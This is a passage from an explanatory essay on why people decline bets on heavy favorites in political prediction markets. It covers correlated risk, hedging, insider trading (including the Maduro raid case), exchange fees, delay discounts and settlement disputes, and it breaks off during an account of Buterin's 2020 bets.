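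Samuelson told his colleague that, to get what he wanted, he should have asked for 100 bets of $1 instead of 100 bets of $100. Insurers similarly reduce the risk to each owner by dividing it among more people. Insuring twice as many ships with the same owners only increases the amount those owners could lose.

A forecaster with $10,000 could therefore divide the $9,500 among fifty favorites at 95 cents, staking $190 on each to win $10. If each favorite has a 98 percent chance and the races are independent, the average gain is still $300. The chance of an overall loss rises from 2 percent to about 8 percent, but the loss would usually be only $100 instead of $9,500. A forecaster with logarithmic utility should refuse the single bet but accept these fifty.

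Political results are often strongly correlated. If polls underestimate a party in one state, they probably do so in similar states too, and a scandal about its leader can hurt its candidates everywhere. Suppose a shared polling error or a scandal like this defeats all fifty favorites in one election out of a hundred, and separate local upsets account for the rest of the 2 percent. The average gain is the same as before, but the forecaster now has a 1 percent chance of losing the entire $9,500. Dividing the money among more favorites in the same election does not reduce that chance.

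Two bets are enough to show the difference. Suppose a bettor with $20,000 and logarithmic utility has staked $9,500 on a Senate candidate with a 98 percent chance. A second bet of the same size, on another 98 percent favorite, is worth making if the races are independent. But if the two candidates will either both win or both lose, the bettor is risking $19,000 to win $1,000. The stake is again 95 percent of the bankroll, so the lowest acceptable probability rises to 98.4 percent. The candidates' 98 percent chance falls short of that, so the bettor should refuse the second bet.

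A forecaster may refuse a contract because they have already made a similar bet, as a reader of Caplan's blog pointed out in 2013. The risk of losing several bets together is easy to overlook when they have different names. Someone who buys No on a coup, a snap election and the president's resignation in the same country could lose all three bets in one crisis.

### When the bet loses at a bad time

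A political result can also affect the rest of a bettor's life. Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, used this fact against Caplan in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). Smith had bet Brad DeLong one pizza dinner against 50 that US inflation would exceed 5 percent by July 2015. He had also bet Patrick Chovanec 25 dinners against one that it would not. If inflation exceeded 5 percent, Smith would win 50 dinners and lose 25, and otherwise he would break even.

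No one could have inferred Smith's opinion about inflation from his two bets together. The bet with Chovanec alone, in which he risked 25 dinners to win one, would have suggested he was very sure that inflation would stay low. Smith added that he might bet on Sarah Palin becoming president just to console himself if she did. That would be a hedge, a bet that pays off when something else goes badly.

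Backing a favorite can have the opposite effect. Suppose that a government employee thinks the incumbent is 98 percent likely to win and expects to be laid off if the challenger wins. After a layoff, each dollar would be worth three times as much to the employee as it would be otherwise. For 100 contracts on the incumbent at 95 cents, counting each dollar at its value to the employee, the average result is

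0.98 × $5 − 0.02 × $95 × 3 = $4.90 − $5.70 = −$0.80

The employee believes 98 percent and is right to refuse, because the lowest acceptable probability has risen to 98.3 percent. Betting on the challenger is now attractive instead. A hundred contracts on the challenger cost $5 and lose $3 on average, but they pay out when the employee most needs money, so they are worth 80 cents more to the employee than they cost. Anyone who inferred the employee's belief from that purchase would wrongly conclude that the employee gave the challenger more than a 5 percent chance.

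Philosophers and economists speak of state-dependent utility when the value of a dollar depends on what happens. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers this the main obstacle to inferring beliefs from choices. One cannot tell from a single bet whether someone wants a contract because they think the event is likely or because they would need the money if it happened.

In this example, refusing is justified only if a dollar would be worth at least 2.6 times as much after the feared result. That is plausible for an employee who would lose their job, but much less so for someone who would only be upset. The employee's reason to refuse is as strong at $95 as at $950, whereas ordinary caution about losses weakens as the stake shrinks.

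Hedging also justifies refusing a bet only when the bet would lose money in the outcome the person fears. If the employee feared the incumbent instead, the contract would pay off when money was most useful, and buying it at 95 cents would be sensible if the employee gave the incumbent more than about an 86 percent chance. Hedging therefore doesn't explain why someone who is nearly sure that a politician they dread will win would still refuse to bet on it.

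### Risk premiums in market prices

If enough people share this fear, they could move the price. Buyers want a higher average return on a contract that would lose them money at a bad time, and economists call the extra return a risk premium. *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* gives the example of an England football supporter with $10 who counts an England win as worth another $10 and a defeat as a loss of $8. With logarithmic utility, the supporter would pay up to 91 cents per $1 of payout for a first small contract on England losing, despite believing the chance of a loss is only 50 percent.

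According to the essay, fans like this probably have little effect on prices. Traders who do not care about football, or who are much richer, can sell to them at a profit, and competition among those traders brings the price back toward 50 cents. A premium lasts only when nearly everyone dreads the same event, as investors dread a recession. An election that frightens half the country and pleases the other half is more like the football match. But one that most wealthy traders expected to damage the economy might keep a premium.

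If so, the favorite would be a little too cheap whenever the longshot was the outcome that traders feared. But Bürgi and colleagues found small positive returns on contracts above 50 cents across a wide range of subjects on Kalshi, and few people need to hedge against an Oscar result. A premium also helps explain only why someone worried about the election declines to buy the favorite, since it would give anyone indifferent to the result an extra reason to buy.

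### Whether people really think about their whole portfolio

Tyler Cowen summed up Smith's view by saying that portfolios reveal beliefs, while bets reveal personality and public posturing. Caplan answered in 2013 that nobody can infer a person's views on economic policy from their investments. He noted that Cowen constantly changes his mind but has kept the same simple investment strategy for years. Ordinary people put their decisions into separate mental accounts, so when they bet on inflation they think about inflation, not about how the bet fits with their mortgage.

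Alex Tabarrok took a middle position in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, saying that bets usually reveal beliefs because most bets are hard to offset. He had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and nobody can buy protection against that on a market. Dourado observed in *Some points on betting* that by then everyone in the argument accepted that a single bet could be a hedge, and that much of what people own, in the broad sense, is not for sale on any market.

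Caplan is probably right that few people work out how a $95 bet would affect their total exposure to inflation. But the government employee does not need a calculation to see that losing a bet and a job on the same night would be worse than losing the bet alone. A job is the kind of asset Cowen had in mind.

Mental accounts also support the case for caution more than Caplan acknowledged. If people keep their betting money separate, as Sullivan also suspected, they will judge a $95 loss against that small fund instead of their total savings, and the fund becomes the bankroll in the formula. A forecaster with $50,000 in savings and $100 set aside for bets must then be at least 98.4 percent sure of winning to risk $95 of the $100, so one who is only 98 percent sure will refuse.

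## The case that the other side may know more

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, peeks at it and offers a bet to a person who has not seen it. For the second person, heads is still 50 percent likely, but that person would be foolish to accept even odds, because the first person will always pick the winning side.

Adverse selection gives a forecaster a reason to refuse a bet even if they haven't exaggerated their forecast and don't dislike risk. An outcome may be 98 percent likely given everything the public knows, but buying a contract on it at 95 cents may still lose money on average if some of the sellers know more than the public.

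### "Bet or update"

Abram Demski's *Kelly Bet or Update?* describes "bet or update", a rule for disagreements that circulates among "rationalists", an online community interested in clear reasoning. Under this rule, someone who is offered a bet should either take it or change their opinion until the bet no longer looks profitable.

A forecaster who thinks an outcome is 98 percent likely needs only a fairly small change in belief to refuse a bet on it at 95 cents. The forecaster's odds are 49 to 1, and the bet breaks even at 19 to 1. The forecaster should therefore refuse if the offer is more than about 2.6 times as likely to be made when the outcome won't happen as when it will. To an observer, this looks just like the retreat Caplan describes, since the forecaster was sure a minute ago and now is not, but here the forecaster is sensibly treating the offer as evidence.

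The strength of that evidence depends on who makes the offer and how much they will risk. In *Bets and updating*, Rischel (2019) imagines a stranger who offers 2-to-1 odds on an election that the listener considers a toss-up. At $10 the stranger may just be having fun, but one who will risk $20,000 to win $10,000 has probably looked into the matter. Caplan's offers are weaker evidence about any particular election, because he makes them to anyone who claims to be sure, though his winning record is a good reason to be wary of betting against him.

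Rischel points out that anyone who gives up an opinion over a five-cent bet is hard to exploit for money but very easy to fool. He imagines two superintelligences that can predict both the election and the listener's reaction. Omega mostly wants money and offers only losing bets that the listener will accept. Omicron mostly wants to mislead and offers only bets that will push the listener toward a false belief. A listener who accepts a bet is therefore probably losing money to Omega, and one who updates is probably being misled by Omicron. The listener does best to refuse the bet and still think it was a good one, which the rule forbids.

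Real traders also try to mislead each other. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) found that former congressman George Santos made misleading statements about his travel plans to move the price of a contract on the State of the Union address, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*.

Someone can also refuse a bet without moving toward the other side's opinion. In a comment on Demski's post, the blogger who wrote the original post on "bet or update" imagines a million doors with gold behind one of them. The host picks the right door and two wrong ones, points to one of the three at random, and offers an even bet that the gold is there. The player's estimate for that door should rise from one in a million to one in three, but the player should still refuse. Another reader objected that this information comes from the pointing, not from the offer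 of a bet. More ordinarily, the offer may make someone suspect a trick in the wording, which is not evidence about who will win.

Demski thinks the usual rule is too lenient because a token bet satisfies it. The stricter version, "Kelly bet or update," requires people to stake the full Kelly amount or admit to a lower probability. For someone who believes 98 percent and can buy at 95 cents, that amount is 60 percent of the bankroll. A forecaster with $10,000 who stakes only $95 is acting as if the chance were barely above 95 percent.

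Demski concedes that betting one's savings this way still seems too risky, and suggests setting aside a separate fund of perhaps $100. A reader, Liam Donovan, offered a better defense of small stakes. He pointed out that betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to averaging one's own probability with the market's. Someone who gives one quarter of the weight to their own estimate of 98 percent and three quarters to the market's 95 percent gets 95.75 percent, and would bet a quarter of the Kelly amount, here $1,500. On this view, a forecaster who makes a small bet is partly deferring to the market, and one who refuses to bet is deferring to it completely.

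### When nobody should bet

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved an extreme version of this argument in 1982. Their no-trade theorem applies to rational people who don't enjoy risk, start with the same beliefs, and have already made every trade worth making for reasons other than private information, such as hedging. They then receive private information. If it becomes common knowledge that they all accept some new trade, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, then none of them can expect to gain from the trade.

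In a simple bet, one side wins whatever the other loses. If both sides start from the same beliefs and take into account that both have accepted, their expected gains must add up to zero. Neither will accept an expected loss, so each side's expected gain is exactly zero.

People do trade, so some of these assumptions must fail. Traders disagree from the start, bet for fun or as a hedge, or overrate what they know. A forecaster who finds someone selling a 98 percent favorite at 95 cents has to guess which of these explains the offer. If the seller is an optimist who likes longshots, the price is a bargain.

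### Insiders buy the cheap side

An insider who knows that a 95-cent favorite will win can earn only 5 cents on each 95 staked, while one who knows that it will lose can buy the other side for 5 cents and collect a dollar. Insiders therefore have much more reason to trade when the favorite is going to lose, and their profits come from the people who back it.

Suppose a forecaster offers to buy any number of contracts on the favorite at 95 cents each, and is right that the favorite has a 2 percent chance of losing. Ordinary traders always sell the forecaster 100 contracts. When the favorite is going to lose, insiders sell another 200, putting up only $10.

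In 100 such markets, the favorite wins 98 times, and the forecaster collects on 9,800 contracts. It loses twice, and the forecaster holds 600 worthless ones. So 5.8 percent of the contracts lose (600 of 10,400), although only 2 percent of the favorites do. At this price, the forecaster breaks even when 5 percent of the contracts lose, and so loses about 0.8 cents a contract instead of gaining 3 cents.

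| Contracts insiders sell when the favorite will lose | Insiders' share of all contracts sold | Chance that a contract loses | Average result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% | +3.0 cents |
| 100 | 2.0% | 3.9% | +1.1 cents |
| 158 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 200 | 3.8% | 5.8% | −0.8 cents |
| 500 | 9.1% | 10.9% | −5.9 cents |

Insiders can wipe out a forecaster's edge by selling just 3 percent or so of the contracts the forecaster buys. The forecaster loses 95 cents on each contract bought from an insider and earns an average of only 3 cents on each of the others. With the same 3-cent edge on a 50-cent contract, insiders would have to sell 5.7 percent of the contracts to wipe it out.

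The comparison is different within a single market. The forecaster's side of the 50-cent contract loses so often that 13 insider contracts each time would be enough, but they would earn the insiders only about $6. For a slightly larger stake, the 158 contracts at 5 cents earn them $150, so insiders have a much stronger reason to trade the lopsided contract.

The danger also depends on how the forecaster buys. A forecaster who wants only 100 contracts per market, and can always get them from ordinary traders, loses in 2 percent of markets whatever insiders do. But if other bidders are ahead in the queue and always take the first 100 contracts, the forecaster buys only when insiders are selling and loses every time. If a bid finds a seller only after days of waiting, that seller may be an insider.

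Bookmakers also face bettors who know more than they do, but they have better defenses. Gwern, a commenter on Rischel's post, describes how bookmakers limit well-informed customers to small bets and then use those bets to correct their odds. A forecaster on an exchange cannot limit the other side's bets. Exchanges are also anonymous, which spares bettors the awkwardness of a wager with a friend but prevents them from seeing whether they are betting against an insider.

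### The bets on Maduro's removal

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Prosecutors accuse Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army special forces sergeant who helped plan the raid, of betting on it beforehand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he opened a Polymarket account on December 26, 2025, and then made about 13 bets, all on Yes, on questions such as whether Maduro would lose power by January 31. He allegedly staked about $33,000 and made $409,881 in profit.

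Nearly all of the profit came from the contract on Maduro's removal, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Van Dyke allegedly bought more than 436,000 Yes contracts at an average of about 7.4 cents, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* (2026). The people on the other side in effect paid about 92.6 cents per contract to bet that Maduro would stay. Together they stood to gain about $32,000, but they lost about $404,000.

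Some of the traders who bet that Maduro would stay in power may have judged the public evidence well. A trader who gave him a 97 percent chance of lasting another month would have expected an average gain of more than 4 cents a contract. That estimate could have been reasonable for anyone who did not know about the raid, but it would have been a poor guide to betting against someone who did.

In April, the Justice Department and the CFTC each brought its first case alleging insider trading on a prediction market, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026). Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on December 7, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* quotes his lawyer as saying that "all of this information was out there". *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to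 Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the trial must also address whether these contracts are legally "swaps". The CFTC bases its authority over them on that classification.

The lawyer's argument could decide whether Van Dyke committed a crime, but it doesn't change what the people who bet against him lost, because they would have lost just as much to a careful reader of the news.

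### Informed trading across Kalshi

In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) count trades based on either inside information or superior research as informed. They studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi in two kinds of market. "Single-name" markets depend on one person or company, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. "Broad-based" markets depend on outcomes such as inflation or stock indexes, where nobody has decisive inside information.

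The researchers measured how far each market's price moved in five minutes when buyers of one side outnumbered buyers of the other by a given amount. Large, lasting movements suggest that the buyers knew something others didn't. Prices moved significantly more in single-name markets than in broad-based ones. When the researchers extended the comparison to the rest of Kalshi, political markets fell between the two.

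Prices moved most in weather markets, although no trader can know tomorrow's temperature. Bartlett and O'Hara therefore separated periods when most buyers turned out to be right from periods when most turned out to be wrong. The same imbalance moved the price further when buyers were right than when they were wrong, by a factor of about two in political markets and about fifteen in single-name markets. So informed trading appears in political markets too, but it is much weaker.

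The average for politics combines two kinds of question. An election result depends on millions of voters, and nobody knows it in advance, though some people may have better polls. Whether a senator will support a nominee depends on one person, who may have already told their staff. The contract on Maduro's removal was closer to the second kind. A forecaster has more to fear from insiders when backing No on a resignation or a raid than when backing the leading candidate in a statewide election.

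Sometimes traders have an advantage just because they know the rules. During a Netflix earnings call in January 2026, one of the company's chief executives said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes on a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" rose to about 90 cents. Traders who had noticed that Kalshi required the exact phrase bought No, and within 40 minutes Yes was below 40 cents. The people whose standing offers they accepted lost $85,407 during the call.

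People who bet on favorites get little warning that the other side may know more. Bartlett and O'Hara tested whether a run of one-sided trading predicts losses for makers, the traders who post standing offers. In single-name markets priced between 30 and 70 cents, makers lost money in 43.1 percent of the periods after the most balanced trading and 51.7 percent of those after the most one-sided. The researchers left out more extreme prices because trading there becomes one-sided anyway as the result grows clear, so a rush of buyers on one side at 95 cents may not be a sign that they know more.

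### Rules against insiders

Bartlett and O'Hara explain that US law generally prohibits trading on secrets only when the trade breaches a duty to the source of the information, such as a soldier's promise of secrecy. The CFTC repeated this in an advisory of March 12, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Under that standard, politicians who bet on their own unannounced plans may escape liability, since they cannot misappropriate information from themselves. Polymarket's rules are similar, but Kalshi's are stricter and bar anyone with access to nonpublic information about a contract's subject from trading that contract. By July 2026, members of Congress had introduced at least six bills on insider trading in prediction markets.

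Kalshi has also punished candidates for betting on their own races, even when the bets were tiny. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* describes a candidate in a Texas congressional primary who bought less than $100 of contracts and accepted a five-year suspension and a $784 penalty. Mark Moran, whom Kalshi suspended for trading on his own Senate campaign, is suing the exchange for $15 million. Kalshi asked the court on November 30 to dismiss the case, according to Curcio (2026) in *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets*.

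These measures may discourage some insiders, but they do little for someone deciding whether to buy at 95 cents today. The CFTC is seeking restitution from Van Dyke more than three months after the people who bet against him lost their money.

### Most sellers are not insiders

In a large anonymous market, any given seller is probably an ordinary person with an opinion. Bartlett and O'Hara cite an estimate by Mitts and Ofir that suspicious traders on Polymarket and Kalshi made about $143 million in abnormal profits. By comparison, Kalshi's users traded more than $4.1 billion in February 2026 alone.

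Ordinary traders can also lose enough to pay for the insiders' profits. In the week before the Super Bowl, members of a fraternity learned from Bezos's stepson that Bezos would not attend, and they bought No. The makers on that contract still made $29,274 because so many other people had bought Yes. In single-name markets generally, Yes contracts cost 4.5 percentage points more than their winning rate justified. Makers who only sold Yes, much like a forecaster who always bets against dramatic events, would have earned $9.91 million before fees. Every market in the worst fifth of their results settled Yes, as someone afraid of insiders would expect, but gains in other markets more than covered those losses.

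Bettors have a smaller cushion in political markets, where Bartlett and O'Hara found that Yes contracts cost only about 1.1 points too much, with a wide margin of error. The worked example shows that a bettor can lose money even when about 96 percent of the contracts come from ordinary traders. Bartlett and O'Hara similarly calculate that makers at 90 cents cannot break even on the gap between buying and selling prices if more than about 11 percent of the traders they deal with are informed. At 95 cents, the same formula gives about 5 percent.

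The favorite's price may be low because traders are allowing for insiders. Bartlett and O'Hara discuss models from the early 1990s in which the economist Hyun Song Shin showed that a bookmaker who fears insiders will overcharge for longshots. If sellers of longshots on an exchange did the same, a 98 percent favorite could cost 95 cents without anyone having made a mistake, and the forecaster's three-point edge would be payment for a risk the forecaster had overlooked. Bartlett and O'Hara doubt that Kalshi's prices work this way, since market makers there compete and none can set the odds alone. They attribute the overpricing of longshots to optimistic buyers.

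Whether fear of insiders justifies refusing a bet depends mostly on what the question is about. To cancel a three-point edge, informed traders would have to supply about 3 percent of the contracts the forecaster buys and win on all of them. That is easy to imagine when a few officials already know that a minister will resign, but much harder when the result depends on several million people who have not yet voted.

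## The case that the gain does not cover delay, fees and settlement risk

A forecaster who is right about a 98 percent favorite still has to wait for the money, even if no insiders are betting against them. In the running example, a $95 stake earns $3 on average, or about 3.2 percent. An account paying 4 percent a year would earn as much in about nine and a half months, with no chance of losing the $95. If the contract pays later than that, the account is the better investment.

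Delay costs more on a favorite than on an even bet. To earn the same $3 on a 50-cent contract, the forecaster ties up only $50, so a year's wait costs $2 in lost interest instead of $3.80.

Delay hardly matters close to the event. A week before payment, the lost interest on $95 is about 7 cents, and someone who could repeat a 3.2 percent gain every week would have about five times their starting money after a year. Delay can therefore explain why a forecaster ignores a 95-cent contract on next year's election, but not why they ignore one on an election next Tuesday.

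The trouble of opening an account, which put Scott Sumner off, is the same at any date. Earning $3 is poor pay for an hour of paperwork. But betting $9,500, which would earn $300 on average, takes no more work. The paperwork should therefore make people more willing to bet large sums than small ones, but Caplan thought he saw the opposite.

### What the exchanges charge

In a 2022 filing with the CFTC, Kalshi gave its general trading fee, in dollars, as

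fee = 0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*)

where *C* is the number of contracts and *P* the price. Kalshi rounds the result up to the next cent and charges nothing at settlement. For 100 contracts at 95 cents, the fee is 34 cents. According to River Markets, takers still paid this rate in 2026, while makers paid a quarter of it, or about 8 cents here.

As InGame (2026) points out, the formula gives lower fees for contracts priced near 0 or 100 cents. On the 50-cent contract with the same three-point edge, the fee is $1.75, which is more than half of the average gain, compared with about a ninth on the favorite. InGame reports that Kalshi used to charge makers either nothing or a flat quarter of a cent per contract, which would be 25 cents in this example.

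Some platforms still charge a flat fee. InGame lists Robinhood's at 2 cents a contract and warns that this is expensive for people who buy longshots. It is also expensive for people who buy favorites, since it takes $2 of the forecaster's $3 gain. Polymarket's US exchange charged much less in April 2026, when its *Trading Fee Schedule* set the taker's fee at 0.10 percent of the amount paid.

PredictIt, an older American site, takes 10 percent of the profit on a winning trade and another 5 percent of any withdrawal, according to Prediction Hunt. These fees can turn a correct bet into a loss. If someone buys a contract at 98 cents on an outcome that is certain, it pays $1, and PredictIt takes a fifth of a cent from the profit. After the 5 percent withdrawal fee, the bettor has 94.8 cents, about 3 cents less than they paid.

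| Where the forecaster buys 100 contracts at 95 cents | Fees | Average gain left |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, as a maker | about $0.08 | $2.92 |
| Polymarket US, as a taker | about $0.10 | $2.90 |
| Kalshi, as a taker | $0.34 | $2.66 |
| Robinhood | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| PredictIt, withdrawing at once | $5.48 after a win | −$2.37 |

On PredictIt, a bettor who withdraws after each win cannot make money on any contract bought above about 94.5 cents, however sure they are. Someone who leaves the money on the site and keeps betting pays the withdrawal fee only once, but still pays the tax on profits. Refusing a 95-cent contract there is therefore almost no evidence of how confident a person is.

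Fees and delay both raise the break-even probability, which becomes the price plus the fee, plus the interest that the money would have earned elsewhere. The next table assumes Kalshi's taker fee and interest of 4 percent a year.

| Wait for payment | Break-even probability | Average gain left at 98 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95.7% | $2.35 |
| 3 months | 96.3% | $1.72 |
| 6 months | 97.2% | $0.77 |
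| 12 months | 99.2% | −$1.15 |

A forecaster who says 98 percent but believes 97 should not buy if the payout is six months away, and if it is a year away, even a forecaster who believes 98 should not buy.

### Discounts for delay on Polymarket

If enough traders make this calculation, they will pay less for contracts that settle later. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe the result with a simple model:

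price = probability × *D*

Here *D* is the value today of a dollar paid at settlement. If *D* is 0.97, a contract on an outcome with a 98 percent chance costs 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95 cents. In that case, the sellers in the running example may completely agree with the forecaster about the election. They pay the three-point edge to have their money now, so a forecaster who refuses the trade is in effect declining to lend to them.

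To estimate *D*, Gebele and Matthes needed contracts whose outcome hardly anyone doubted. They started with all 323,342 markets that Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025 and kept the 36,349 that stayed open for at least two weeks, had some trading and had one side priced at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They also excluded markets in which the favorite's price later fell sharply and, for their main estimates, markets that let traders convert linked positions into cash.

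They then took the highest prices at each distance from settlement, reasoning that traders had the least doubt about those outcomes. If the most expensive contracts cost 98 cents half a year before settlement, for example, a buyer who is sure to win earns about 4.1 percent a year. The implied returns averaged 3.1 percent a year when they used the very highest prices, and 4.4 and 6.9 percent when they used slightly lower cutoffs.

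These discounts explain much of a pattern that otherwise looks like bad forecasting. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, those further from settlement won more often than their prices implied. The gap widened by about 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days. When Gebele and Matthes divided each price by their estimate of *D*, the widening shrank by 48, 60 or 88 percent, depending on which of the three estimates they used. With the largest discount, the remaining widening could have been chance. The result held when they estimated the discount from some events and applied it to others.

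The correction had a smaller effect on the overall accuracy of prices. On one measure of the gap between prices and winning rates, it removed 20 percent of the error for contracts more than 180 days from settlement, but only about 1 percent for those within 30 days. The implied returns were weakly related to US Treasury yields and only loosely related to rates on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service. They should have moved closely with such rates if traders only wanted compensation for lost interest.

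The main difficulty is that a price of 97 cents may reflect a 3 percent discount for delay, a 3 percent chance of losing, or some of each. Distant events are usually both more doubtful and slower to pay. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt makes their implied returns too high. Their analysis also excludes favorites that later collapsed, which bettors could not have identified at the time, so it may exaggerate how cheap the others were. Their prices are midpoints between the best bid and the best offer, and in a thin market bettors may not have been able to buy at those prices.

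### The bet against the Second Coming

Doubt about the outcome is easier to set aside with the Polymarket contract "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" For months, No cost about 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes calculate that someone who put $1,000 into No would earn about 4.2 percent, but would have to lock up the money for most of the year. A one-year Treasury bill paid about 4 percent at the time, without the risk that a crypto platform would fail or settle the question wrongly.

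Soon after Polymarket opened its market on whether Jesus would return by the end of the year, a skeptic could have won about $13,000 by buying No until the price of Yes fell to 1 cent. The skeptic would have had to leave more than $1 million on Polymarket until the end of the year. Someone with no doubt that No would win could still have declined that bet.

It is harder to see why anyone bought Yes. Some buyers may have been believers, and others may have enjoyed telling their friends about the bet. One Polymarket trader had another explanation: Yes buyers expected more exciting markets to open later in the year, when people holding No would want cash to bet on them. Those holders would sell No cheaply, which would push up the price of Yes. A buyer who had paid 3 cents for Yes could then sell at 6 cents and double their money, even if the event never happened.

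Something similar happened in 2024, when a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky rose from about 0.3 cents in late October to about 1.5 cents on election day, though she had no realistic chance there. The price apparently rose because people who had bet against her in the state wanted cash for other election bets. Anyone who bought in October and sold on election day got back about five times their money. Another trader, who said he knew the largest Yes holders in the Jesus market, thought the theory was right but incomplete because Polymarket's rewards for posting orders also played a part.

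The Kentucky episode shows a risk in treating a contract on a favorite like a savings account. The owner gets the full dollar only by holding it until settlement, and may have to sell at a discount if they need cash when other owners do too.

### Shortening the wait or paying for it

Exchanges can make the wait cheaper by paying interest. Kalshi pays it on traders' collateral, at a rate it can change. If an exchange paid 3 percent and an outside account paid 4, the forecaster would give up only one percentage point a year, and the $3 gain would cover a wait of about three years. Gebele and Matthes found that the highest prices on Kalshi stayed closer to $1 than those on Polymarket and varied less with the time left. This is consistent with interest reducing the cost of waiting, though the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules.

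Polymarket introduced rewards of 4 percent a year, but only for holding certain long-running contracts. Where the rewards apply, they cancel the lost interest in the running example. But Gebele and Matthes say that a trader can collect the 4 percent without betting on the outcome, by holding both Yes and No in a rewarded market, and may then demand a higher return before buying a favorite that carries no reward. The two researchers did not see this effect clearly in recent prices.

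Another method is to return some of the money early. Suppose A, B and C are the only candidates in a race, and a bettor owns No on A and No on B, bought at 96 cents each. A and B cannot both win, so at least one of the two contracts must pay $1. In some Polymarket markets, the bettor can immediately exchange the pair for $1 in cash and a Yes contract on C. That leaves only 92 cents of the original $1.92 tied up.

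The saving grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a race has five candidates and the delay would normally take 4 cents off a contract that is sure to win. Someone who owns No on four of them can convert the set into $3 in cash and one Yes contract, so only $1 of the $4 is delayed. That spreads the 4-cent discount over four contracts, so each No should cost about 99 cents instead of 96. The buyer then has less money tied up but also less to gain. On Polymarket, convertible contracts generally stayed closer to $1, and the effect was stronger in events with more outcomes.

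Kalshi also wants to let some traders bet without putting up the full stake, which is known as trading on margin. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) reported in March that an affiliate, Kinetic Markets, had won a license to offer it. Kalshi still needed the CFTC to approve changes to its rules. In May, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) urged the agency in a letter to prohibit margin on event contracts, especially for ordinary customers.

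In September, Kalshi asked the CFTC to approve a plan for margin trading. The plan would let a few large traders post less than full collateral on some contracts, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*. Hoffman (2026) reported in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* that the request excluded sports, culture and "mentions", which are contracts on whether somebody will say a particular word. Elections remained eligible. The CFTC had not announced an approval by early December.

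Kalshi's clearing house, which holds traders' collateral, is also preparing to accept Treasury securities in place of cash, Srinivasan (2026) reported in November in *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin*. A trader who pledges Treasuries keeps earning interest on them. But the immediate purpose is to support a planned line of stock derivatives, not election contracts.

If a trader could buy $95 worth of the 95-cent favorites on margin, with $20 down, the average gain of $3 would be 15 percent of the cash tied up. The trader would still be liable for the full $95 after a loss, and interest on borrowed money would come out of the $3. Margin could therefore remove much of the objection about delay for large firms, but it would not help an ordinary forecaster with $95. It would also make the objection about large losses worse.

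### Being right and still losing

The forecaster is 98 percent sure of the political outcome, but the contract pays according to how it is settled. On Polymarket's main exchange, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final if nobody objects within two hours. A disputed case can go to a vote among owners of a digital token called UMA.

In March 2025, this process settled a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump. The contract, which had attracted about $7 million in trades, settled as Yes although there was no deal. People who had correctly bet on No lost their stakes, and critics blamed large token holders who could sway the vote.

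Even a careful settlement can depend on details that few political forecasters think about. Gebele and Matthes describe a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the railroad station in Kostyantynivka, a Ukrainian city, by the end of August 2025. The main evidence was the shading on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, so bettors had to forecast the map as well as the war. A clarification added that the shading had to last through the institute's next daily update and that temporary glitches did not count.

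Errors of this kind are much worse for people who back favorites. In the running example, the outcome the forecaster bet on happens 98 times in 100, so a mistaken settlement nearly always turns a win into a loss. Each percentage point of risk of a wrong settlement costs the forecaster about 96 cents of the $3 average gain, so a risk of a little over 3 percent would cancel the edge. The same risk benefits the buyer of the longshot, and part of a longshot's price may reflect the chance of a strange ruling.

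An exchange can also interfere with a bet before the result. In July 2026, Kalshi notified the CFTC of an emergency rule that would have forcibly closed certain trades involving residents of Michigan. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and required Kalshi to fulfill the trades. Those bettors kept their positions but had faced a risk unrelated to their forecasts.

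These problems don't justify refusing every favorite. A settlement is much less likely to be disputed over who won a governor's race than over whether two governments have reached a "deal". A forecaster can also avoid contracts with vague rules just by taking the time to read the rules first.

### Betting on an election that was over

The aftermath of the 2020 US presidential election tested these explanations with large sums. News organizations had declared Joe Biden the winner and Trump's lawsuits were failing, but contracts on Trump still cost around 10 cents on several markets and more on some. Johnson recalls in *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* that people could still make a few cents on the dollar by betting on Biden weeks after Trump had clearly lost.

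Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, describes betting against Trump in an essay that HackerNoon republished. At first he meant only to watch, since he was no expert on American politics and saw no reason to think he knew better than other traders. But people he respected argued that the markets overrated Trump's chances, and before the election he spent $2,000 on contracts that would pay $1 each if Trump lost. He bought them on Augur, a prediction market that runs on Ethereum. His friends thought prices there were wrong because few people who knew much about politics could easily use cryptocurrency. Buterin found this plausible but was not confident in it, so he bet no more at that point.

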